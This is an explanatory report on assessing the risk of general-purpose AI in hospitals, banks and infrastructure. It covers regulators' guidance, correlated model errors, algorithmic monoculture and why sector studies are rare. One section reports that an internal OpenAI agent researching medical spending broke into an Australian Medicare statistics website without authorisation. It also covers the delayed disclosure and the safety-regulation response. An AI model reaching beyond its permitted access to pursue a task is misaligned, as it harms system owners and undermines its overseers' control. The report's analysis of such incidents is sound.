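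The lack of accidents is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. If language models are mostly used for office work, they have had few opportunities to cause a physical accident. Investigators might also miss a model's role in an accident. If an engineer follows a chatbot's advice and opens the wrong breaker, the company's records may show only that the engineer opened it. CISA recommends that companies log an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Until many companies do so, a count of AI incidents in infrastructure will probably be too low.

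### The current guidance for industrial control

CISA and its partners organise their advice around four principles: understand AI, consider whether it is the right tool, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and because such models can invent plausible falsehoods.

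Much of the remaining advice aims to keep an AI's mistakes away from the equipment.

- The plant should send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network.
- A person should be involved before an AI changes how equipment runs.
- Staff should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should keep the skills to do so.
- Contracts should let the operator turn off AI features and require the supplier to report signs that its AI gives bad advice.
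- New systems should go through tests on separate equipment before anyone tries them on the live plant.

The human check is the least certain of these safeguards, given how many errors people missed in the experiments on over-reliance. CISA recognises part of the problem, warning that false alarms can distract operators and asking companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, suppose an AI checks 500 pumps every day, a pump develops a fault on one day in 10,000, and the AI detects 95% of faults but raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy pumps. In a year, the AI will find 17 of about 18 faults but raise more than 1,800 false alarms, or five a day. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and operators may well learn to ignore them all.

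The guidance also includes an example assessment for a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets clear targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failing generator could be far more serious, yet the example sets no limit on how often the AI may do so. It doesn't estimate how likely either error is. The same agency's first template for the sector assessments left out likelihood too, so the omission may be a habit.

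CISA states that all actions under the guidance are voluntary, and it acknowledges that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. CISA also considers it an open question whether tools that explain an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, plans to give more detailed advice in a profile that will adapt its general framework for AI risk to critical infrastructure. The sectors include energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). So far there is only a two-page outline from April, Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026). The profile was still at that stage on 30 September, when NIST last updated its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017).

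Sheh and Stanley want the profile to help operators tell suppliers exactly what they need. They also name requirements that many office programs don't have to meet, such as deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. Language models usually don't meet this requirement because their developers add some randomness to the answers. An engineer can often reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording of a question may still change the answer. Some of the systems in the outline combine AI with a simpler safety mechanism, such as a robot with a deterministic controller that stops it safely.

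### What aviation and nuclear regulators ask for

Aviation and nuclear regulators have long dealt with software whose failure can kill many people. Before they approve a safety-critical system, they normally require the company to define what it does and under which conditions. This is stricter than stating an intended use, because the definition must also cover the system's inputs, limits and response to failures.

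The manufacturer of a large passenger aircraft has to consider how each system could fail and how severe the result would be. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the probability of a catastrophic failure has to be around one in a billion per flight hour or less. The manufacturer can't demonstrate such a low rate just by flying, because by the rule of thumb used earlier it would need three billion hours without a failure. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, this would take 1,000 years.

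Regulators therefore also examine how the manufacturer developed the software. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. They can do this for a program that lowers the landing gear, but a language model has billions of learned numbers that nobody can match individually to requirements. Under European aviation guidance from 2024, developers should deal with this partly by defining the conditions in which a machine-learning system will work. The guidance doesn't cover systems that keep learning in use, since these could change after approval.

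Nuclear rules have a similar structure. The designer of a reactor's protection system has to list the events it must handle, the measurements it will use and the limits at which it must act. For example, it might have to shut down the reactor within a set time if pressure passes a certain value. The system must still work after any single failure, and a fault in the ordinary control system must not disable it. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States jointly suggested thinking about AI in terms of how serious its failure would be and how independently it acts. The FDA is considering almost the same two scales for medical devices.

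An airline or a nuclear plant could still use a general-purpose model for paperwork, such as searching maintenance manuals, because approving a search tool takes far less evidence than approving a flight control. But an AGI with as many tasks as MILTON, the imagined manager of a state's roads, would be very hard to approve under rules like these, because its operators could not list everything it might do.

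A bounded function does not guarantee safety either. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS whose one narrow job was to push the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Boeing had overestimated the share of errors that pilots would catch, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

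A US water company generally needs no comparable approval before it installs an AI assistant, but it could use the same method. The AI could recommend any chlorine dose, while a simple controller would accept only doses between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre and change the dose by at most 0.2 milligrams per litre each hour. Engineers could test these two rules thoroughly without knowing how the AI works. The rules would prevent an extreme dose, but the AI could still recommend 1 milligram per litre when contaminated water needs 3. The limit on hourly changes could then make the mistake worse, because raising the dose to 3 would take ten hours unless the operator could override the controller.

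## Failures that several sectors share

An analyst who looks at only one sector can miss dangers that start outside it. Many hospitals, banks and utilities depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so one flaw, faulty update or outage can affect them all on the same day. Harm can also come from an AI that nobody in the sector uses, as an Australian government agency found out in 2026.

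### One cause, many failures

In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail together. Thapa and colleagues point out that a single compromise can spread through a shared model, online service, software library, document collection or update channel. A water company and a bank might share all of these without any physical connection, so planners who map only pipes and cables will miss the link. Tools that list an AI system's dependencies could reveal it, but Thapa and colleagues consider them immature.

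Suppose that *n* organisations each use an AI system that fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each system contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number that fail. Correlation adds another *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each system paired with each of the *n* − 1 others, so

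variance = *n* *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever the correlation *r*. With 100 organisations and *p* = 0.01, that is one failure a day. But the standard deviation rises from about 1 at *r* = 0 to about 5.5 at *r* = 0.3.

Many patterns of failure can produce the same variance. In one simple pattern, on a fraction *r* of days, either all the organisations fail, with probability *p*, or none does. On the other days they fail independently.

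| Correlation (*r*) | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation | How often all 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | Practically never |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.4 | Once in 27 years |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | Once in 2.7 years |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5.5 | Once in 11 months |

Nothing fails on 55% of days at *r* = 0.3, compared with 37% at *r* = 0, so the more dangerous arrangement looks more reliable most of the time.

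Over many years, the total number of failures is the same in every row, so correlation matters only if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones, which they often do. When one hospital loses the system that sorts its emergency patients, its neighbours can take the ambulances unless they have lost the same system. In the formula for expected harm, correlation then raises *c*, the average harm, while *N* and *p* stay the same. Like a financial supervisor, a health ministry could check its own sector for shared models, but it would still not know whether the hospitals' telephone company depends on the same provider.

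A fault in April 2026 shows how far problems at one shared supplier can spread, although AI had no known part in it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had technical problems. According to MediRecords' *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026), users of MediRecords' medical software could not validate patients' identity numbers, so they could not prescribe electronically, claim Medicare payments or open patients' national health records. MediRecords could do little except report the fault and wait.

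### Outages at AI providers

On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update at OpenAI cut many of its AI chips off from the network. ChatGPT gave errors for hours, and so did the interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours. A clinic that kept one chatbot as a backup for the other could have lost both, even though they come from competing companies.

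Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for only 13 minutes a year. The general formula for the chance that both are down is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*),

and at *r* = 0.3 the two would be down together for about 13 hours a year. A backup is still worth having, but the clinic should check which suppliers the two providers share before it relies on the first figure. Staff who can do the work by hand are a more independent backup, as long as the clinic hasn't let them go.

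There seems to be little public evidence of how these outages affected patients or bank customers. Providers report how long their services were down, but a hospital that switches to paper records for an afternoon has little reason to announce it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A model can also be wrong while it is running normally. Choosing a different model from everyone else protects an organisation from this only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using existing sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. The first set had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In the second set, with 349 models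 and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. The more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

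These percentages describe which mistake two models make once both are wrong, while *r* depends on how often they are wrong about the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some evidence about *r*. All 37 models it tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had independently got half the questions wrong, the expected number that all 37 failed would be practically zero. Some of the 160 questions were probably just hard, and the paper attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

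The pattern also appears in more recent work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model, at 90.5%. By comparison, 15 models that were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach 99.6% by majority vote. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but someone who doesn't know the law can't tell which model to believe. (Some of the gap to the best model may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.)

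These are multiple-choice tests, in which one tempting option can mislead many models in the same way. Free-text answers can differ in more ways, so the percentages may be lower in a clinic or bank. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were correlated too.

Shared mistakes weaken any safeguard in which one model checks another. Suppose a clinic's chatbot and a second model that checks it each get 5% of questions about medicines wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one question in 400. If their errors had a correlation of *r* = 0.3, both would be wrong on about one in 60. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

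### When everyone uses the same algorithm

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, economists and computer scientists call the situation algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that an algorithm can improve one firm's hiring but make all firms worse off if they all adopt it. Two firms with separate ways of judging applicants may each spot someone the other missed, but this advantage disappears if both use the same ranking.

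Monoculture can also exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview at all. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%.

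The 20% is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because firms with perfect judgement would also agree with each other. If they all wanted the same skills, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would again get no interviews. Exclusion is unfair when the firms share a mistake, such as undervaluing foreign degrees, but the exclusion rate can't distinguish a shared mistake from agreement about real ability.

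Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those who get offers tend to have several to choose from. This argument doesn't easily apply to medicine, since a patient gains nothing from receiving the same wrong diagnosis at three hospitals.

Kim and colleagues also cite work by Raghavan on competition, in which a firm may do better with a less accurate model than its rivals use, simply because the model is different. A hospital has no such incentive to differ, because it doesn't lose business when the hospital across town makes the same mistakes. It is sensible for each hospital to buy the most accurate model, but if they all do, *r* may rise for the whole sector.

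### Can a shared model be safer?

Sharing a model has advantages. If 100 organisations use the same one, they can pay for one thorough test instead of 100 superficial ones. When someone finds a flaw, the developer can correct it for everybody at once, including a small clinic that would never have noticed it.

Suppose that better testing cuts *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 but that sharing raises *r* from 0 to 0.3. The 100 organisations would then have one failure every ten days instead of one a day. In the simple pattern above, they would also all fail together about once in nine years. If a separate failure costs 1 and a simultaneous failure of all 100 costs *K*, the daily costs are equal when

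1 = 0.07 + 0.0003 × *K*,

which gives *K* = 3,100. (The 0.07 is the cost of the remaining separate failures.) Sharing is therefore worthwhile unless each failure does more than 31 times as much harm when all 100 happen together. For chatbots that explain overdraft fees, sharing would almost certainly win. For systems that send ambulances to hospitals, it might not.

The calculation assumes that the shared test finds most of what can go wrong, but a test of the model can't cover a clinic's out-of-date medicine lists or a bank's payment limits.

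A quick fix also depends on someone noticing the fault. Organisations notice an outage within minutes, but plausible wrong advice may go unnoticed for months, especially if other models give the same advice. The update system that delivers fixes can also deliver faults just as fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

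A developer can keep much of the benefit with less of the danger by sending each update to a few customers first. If one organisation in 100 gets the update a day early and a fault appears that day, the other 99 avoid it. This works badly for faults that are rare or slow to appear, and urgent security fixes may not be able to wait. In October 2026, Australian agencies took several government websites down to patch them after researchers had used AI to find flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). PHP's developers could correct the flaws once for everyone, but each agency still had to install the fix.

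### An AI that the sector never adopted

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

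The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, deleted data or set up lasting access. Smalley and Greig (2026) also report, in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, that the agent did not reach individual medical records. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

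The delay drew more criticism. Information Age pieced together most of these dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
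| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which helps explain the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already recorded the breach. The Australian government accounts for only the last nine days, so even a perfect response on its part would have shortened the delay by about a tenth.

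OpenAI apologised in late September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better. It named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed in June and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

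The government also ordered a review of its own preparations. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a new kind of incident like this one. The department expects more such incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

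On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. The planned standards would require companies to control security at every stage of a model's development and use, and to report incidents quickly or face penalties. The review also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model they developed. ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing law.

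A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, but not the 54 days before, when the company hadn't noticed it. The requirement to control security during development matters more here, because the agent was not on sale and rules that apply only to released models would not have covered it.

A sector-level assessment that starts from the intended use of each AI system would also have missed it. Services Australia had not deployed this agent, so the agent's *N* in the formula for expected harm was zero, which made the expected harm zero too. An ordinary security assessment could have found the weakness in the website, since a human intruder could have used it too. But security analysts often estimate the likelihood of an attack by asking who would have a motive, and few criminals would bother with a website of medical statistics. For an agent assigned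 to research medical spending, it was an obvious place to look. PM&C now advises agencies to reconsider which systems autonomous AI might target.

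## Why the studies are rarely done

Few studies of general-purpose AI in a particular sector reach the public, although analysts know how to do them and hospitals, banks and utilities have good reasons to want the results. This may be because nobody has specified what the AI should do, or because outsiders can't get the data. Safety research may follow what models can do rather than where people use them. The right experts may not work together, or the models may change before anyone can finish studying them.

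Some of the missing studies probably exist but stay private. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, says employers there must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. Employers have little reason to publish these assessments. Explaining the shortage therefore means explaining why people don't publish studies as well as why they don't do them.

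### Nobody has said what the AI should do

Hazard analysts compare what a system might do with what it should do, so they can't start until someone has described its tasks and limits. A report on the website of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator, describes hazard analysis as very difficult when nobody has specified how an AI should behave.

This explanation works well for AGI, because most of the articles that McLean and colleagues reviewed never state what the AGI would do. But the writers could have specified this themselves, as the MILTON team did, though that meant studying a system they had invented.

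The explanation works less well for models already in use, because a deployer can give the model a narrow task. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a tool at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The tool reads a patient's colonoscopy reports, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends when the patient should come back. It is supposed to follow a published US guideline, so a tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

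Safety engineers are also adapting their methods. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), from HSE, proposes ways to apply traditional risk assessment to autonomous AI in industry. The nuclear report recommends monitors that keep an AI within limits, and engineers could specify and test a monitor even if they can't specify the AI. Missing specifications don't seem to be the main obstacle, because if they were, there should be many published assessments of narrow jobs like the hospital's, and there don't seem to be.

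Some deployers don't fully know what their own systems contain. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build or run AI systems at work. Some of them realised only midway through the interview that their system contained several machine-learning models. A hazard analysis would have to start by identifying those models.

### The data are private

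Strauss and colleagues argue that AI developers have the best evidence of how their products fail in use and the least reason to publish it. A developer can see users' conversations, safety incident reports and its own test results. Outside researchers usually get a general description of the model and restricted access to it, or a partnership in which the company must approve what they publish. Records that reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation could help someone sue the company, so Strauss and colleagues consider secrecy economically rational. They contrast AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, whose manufacturers face independent tests and must disclose the results.

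Unequal access to data is well documented, but companies' motives are harder to establish. Publicly available research seems to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may be withholding work for competitive reasons, but they also note that it has shifted from pure research towards products. Universities have no commercial chatbots to protect, yet the share of their papers on high-stakes topics was only slightly larger than that of companies. Perhaps companies lack the motive to study these topics and universities lack the data, but the paper counts can't confirm this.

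Developers have published more since then. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations, Clio, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that built products on its models, so it would normally have missed a hospital's chatbot. Anthropic began to publish figures on business traffic in September 2025. In the same month, OpenAI and outside economists released a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, all from consumer accounts. Analysts can use these figures to estimate how often people ask about medicine or money, but not how often the answers were wrong or whether anyone came to harm.

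In May 2025 OpenAI also released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations built with 262 physicians. In August it reported scores on the test in the system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanies a new model. HealthBench is still a model-level assessment, because nobody in the test has to act on the answers.

Commercial incentives can also encourage companies to publish studies when the results are likely to help sales. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the maker of an AI that handles patient education, follow-ups and paperwork had 6,234 US clinicians help evaluate more than 307,000 calls. OpenAI's staff helped write the study of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Google and several Singapore agencies tested AI agents in public services. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) lists risks to oversight, cybersecurity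 and privacy as well as benefits. So commercial incentives may do more to bias the published studies than to reduce the number published.

Developers don't hold most of the information a sector-level assessment needs. A clinic, for example, knows how many drafts its nurses read, how many errors they catch and what happened to the patients. A regulator can collect some of this information without a developer's help. Burges Salmon's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors* reports that HSE gathered more than 250 current and potential uses of AI in the industries it regulates. The organisations described their own uses, and a list of uses is only the first step in an assessment.

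Deployers' secrecy may therefore matter more than developers'. Changi General Hospital let an outside firm test its tool, but the results are "confidential to the deployer and tester". The US agencies' assessments of AI in infrastructure are confidential too. The UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), so a water company there can't easily learn from another's mistake. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and concluded that opaque supply chains are a structural barrier to safety.

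Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to developers' data. Verified academics would get limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. Companies that shared data would get some legal protection, as US banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Access would also test the explanation, because if sector studies remained rare once the records were available, missing data from developers could not have been the main cause.

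### Safety research follows capabilities

A developer can't list every use of its model, so it looks for abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies in which 12 developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Nine of the 12 track two to four risk categories, typically chosen from

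- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of human control, including AI that does AI research by itself.

None of these is a sector. Only Google DeepMind covers all four, and most of the developers don't explain why they leave other risks out. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria for including a risk. For example, it must be severe and "net new". A chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen probably wouldn't count as net new, because people already gave each other such advice before chatbots existed.

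The lists are also unlikely to grow by themselves. All 12 developers scored 10% or less for having a process to discover new categories of risk, and none publishes scores for the likelihood or severity of the risks it tracks. (Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, so a company may do more in practice, and Anthropic has revised its framework since.)

The law may make this pattern harder to change. Developers can comply with part of the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that requires a framework of this kind. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. If a company added commitments about hospitals to its framework, regulators could enforce those too.

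Some funders and governments divide the work in the same way. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The UK AI Security Institute describes a joint test of AI agents by government institutes from several countries, in which Singapore's institute led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the UK's led the work on cybersecurity. The UK institute began in 2023 with a broad remit for AI safety, which the government had narrowed towards national security by February 2025.

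There is good evidence that much safety research is organised by capability, but less evidence that this explains the shortage of sector studies. The frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a hospital can study its own chatbot whether or not OpenAI's framework covers it. Strauss and colleagues trace the pattern partly to ideas about existential risk, which treat the model itself as the source of danger. They support this with history and examples, but their counts can't separate the influence of these ideas from that of commercial motives. Some researchers would also defend the pattern because they think the worst risks don't depend on the sector.

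The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes an exception, a £59 million UK programme in which nine teams work on mathematical safety guarantees for AI in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

### Different experts, journals and budgets

Estimating the risk of using a language model in a hospital requires knowing both how often the model invents a dose and what nurses do with its drafts. Someone who studies language models may know the first and a hospital's safety officer the second, so nobody can make the estimate unless they share what they know.

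Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between AI companies and universities. This finding can't show whether AI researchers work with experts in other fields, because a computer scientist and a heart surgeon at Stanford would both count as academic. A direct test would count how often AI safety papers and medical or financial papers share authors or cite each other.

Publication habits could also keep the groups apart. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases (assurance cases) for the alignment of advanced AI, from companies, research groups and the UK government. None of it had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field works to short deadlines. A doctor who searches only peer-reviewed journals would miss all of it. However, this is one small topic and may not be typical.

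The evidence on money is more direct. The UK AI Security Institute has run a grant scheme for each kind of research:

| | Systemic safety | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect the sectors and systems that use AI | Make AI systems safer and more predictable |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Projects funded | 20 | 60 |
| Money | £4 million at first, £8.5 million planned | £27 million |
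| Per project | Up to £200,000 | £450,000 on average |

The figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* and Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026). Companies and other governments contributed to the alignment funding, so the gap overstates the difference in the UK government's own priorities.

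Applicants had about the same chance of success in both schemes, roughly one in 15 for systemic safety and one in 13 for alignment. The many unsuccessful applications to study AI in society suggest that money is scarcer than willing experts, although many of them may have been weak or had little to do with a particular sector. Other grants for sector research can be small. The Lloyd's Register Foundation is spending £180,000 on a review of AI in safety-critical industries, according to its *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI*.

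Experts' time is another constraint. Even safety researchers who know which expert to ask may have to wait for help. The firm that tested the tool at Changi General Hospital needed specialists to define a good answer for every situation, but found it hard to get continuing help from them because they were busy.

### The models change too quickly

If a study takes a year and the hospital's supplier updates its model every four months, the results describe a model the hospital no longer uses. Coldicutt and colleagues report that new risks appeared almost daily during their review, far faster than standards and regulations change.

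Sector projects take a long time. The UK's first test scheme for AI medical devices ran from May 2024 to March 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The Australian government tested a draft assessment tool in 21 agencies in late 2024, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) published the findings on 17 November 2025. Google and Singapore's agencies tested AI agents for four months from August 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. Their report came out in May 2026.

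In the last two cases, much of the delay came after the trials. The Google report appeared about five months after testing ended, a gap longer than the testing itself. The organisations could have shortened this delay by publishing early results, however fast the models were changing.

A new model also doesn't invalidate the whole assessment, because the patients, the records and the prescribing software are still the same. Suppose a clinic spends 400 hours on its analysis, including 40 on testing the model's answers, and gets four updates a year. Repeating everything after each update would take 1,600 hours a year, but repeating only the tests would take 160. The clinic would also have to recheck how many errors the nurses catch.

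Tests can be quick once experts have agreed on the right answers. The work at Changi General Hospital took the hospital and the testing firm about 30 hours and covered around 100 past reports. As with Utah's first 100 prescriptions, that is too few for a precise figure, so a drop in the tool's accuracy from 95% to 92% after an update could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 reports, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, but experts would have to label ten times as many reports.

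Speed therefore makes it hard to keep error rates up to date. It is a much weaker reason not to describe the work, find the hazards or check the safeguards, and it can't explain why finished assessments stay private.

### Singapore pairs deployers with testers

If an obstacle explains the shortage, removing it should lead to more studies. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot removed several. It began in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which supplied the technical skills. Each organisation provided an application built for a specific task. The application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the testers had to examine all of it, not just the underlying model, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the government agency that helped to launch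 the pilot.

The pilot produced 17 case studies from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, in about four months. Participants found it hard to decide what to test. The AI Verify Foundation reports that they rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content, and that they needed human experts at every stage. The pilot suggests that ready-made benchmarks seldom fit, although one that any hospital or bank could use would make these studies much cheaper.

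In the case study from Changi General Hospital, the testers compared the eight extracted facts with the experts' answers and checked the recommendation separately. Sometimes the tool got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. This can happen if, for example, a patient has so many polyps that the guideline calls for an early repeat whatever their size. Testing only the recommendations would have missed the error, which could lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient.

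The hospital wanted to use the tool on a large scale without a person checking every summary. Safety would then depend mostly on the tool's error rate, which the hospital has kept confidential. The case study also doesn't estimate how many patients would come back too late, or what would happen to them.

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025. Tests last up to three months and end with a published case study or report, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That apparently includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group has 13. Changi General Hospital returned to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. None of the 13 new tests is about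 electricity, water or transport.

Thirty applications in 15 months is a modest number, but it shows that missing specifications and divided expertise can be overcome. Cost remains a problem. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, one participant complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without large security budgets or deep knowledge of language models. Others wanted formal accreditation for testing firms, and common standards so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Singapore announced an accreditation programme in May 2026.

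### The UK pays for research

The UK's systemic safety grants tackled the shortage of money. Several of the 20 projects they funded concern a particular sector. CLIO is about putting language models into clinical use and overseeing them. Others deal with telecoms networks, investment advice, courts and training data for driverless vehicles. SAFEHAZ, led by HSE's research centre and the company Emlyn Square, is about AI at sites where a major accident could happen, such as chemical plants.

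The institute expected the projects to produce important findings within 12 months. HSE now lists its research on AI at major-hazard sites as completed. It has started a follow-up, ThinkSHARP, on how leaving part of their thinking to AI affects people's own performance. In March 2026 Emlyn Square was surveying engineers and safety professionals about how they use AI in their decisions, according to HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026).

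Neither SAFEHAZ nor CLIO seems to have a full public report yet. Grants evidently get sector research started, but it is too early to tell how much of it outsiders will be able to read. A follow-up project is a good sign, because a regulator that keeps studying the same sites can update its findings when the AI changes.

### Fabric asks organisations to describe their safeguards

Jorgensen and colleagues created Fabric, a public collection of AI deployments, to address the lack of information about AI in use. Over five months they sent more than 80 invitations, wrote to mailing lists and collected 20 deployments. In interviews of about 45 minutes each, the researchers and the interviewee drew a diagram of how the AI fits into the work. The examples include a chest X-ray tool, a system for lending decisions and a local government chatbot. Some use older or simpler kinds of AI rather than general-purpose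 models.

| Who decides | Deployments |
|---|---|
| The AI's output is final | 4 |
| The AI decides some cases and a person decides the rest | 4 |
| A person approves or rejects the AI's output | 5 |
| A person does the work with help from the AI | 7 |

An insurance system in the second group rejects simple claims by itself when its confidence is high enough, and passes the others to an employee. To estimate how many errors this insurer catches, an analyst would need to know that employees never see some of the rejections, though customers can appeal. The analyst could not learn this by testing the model.

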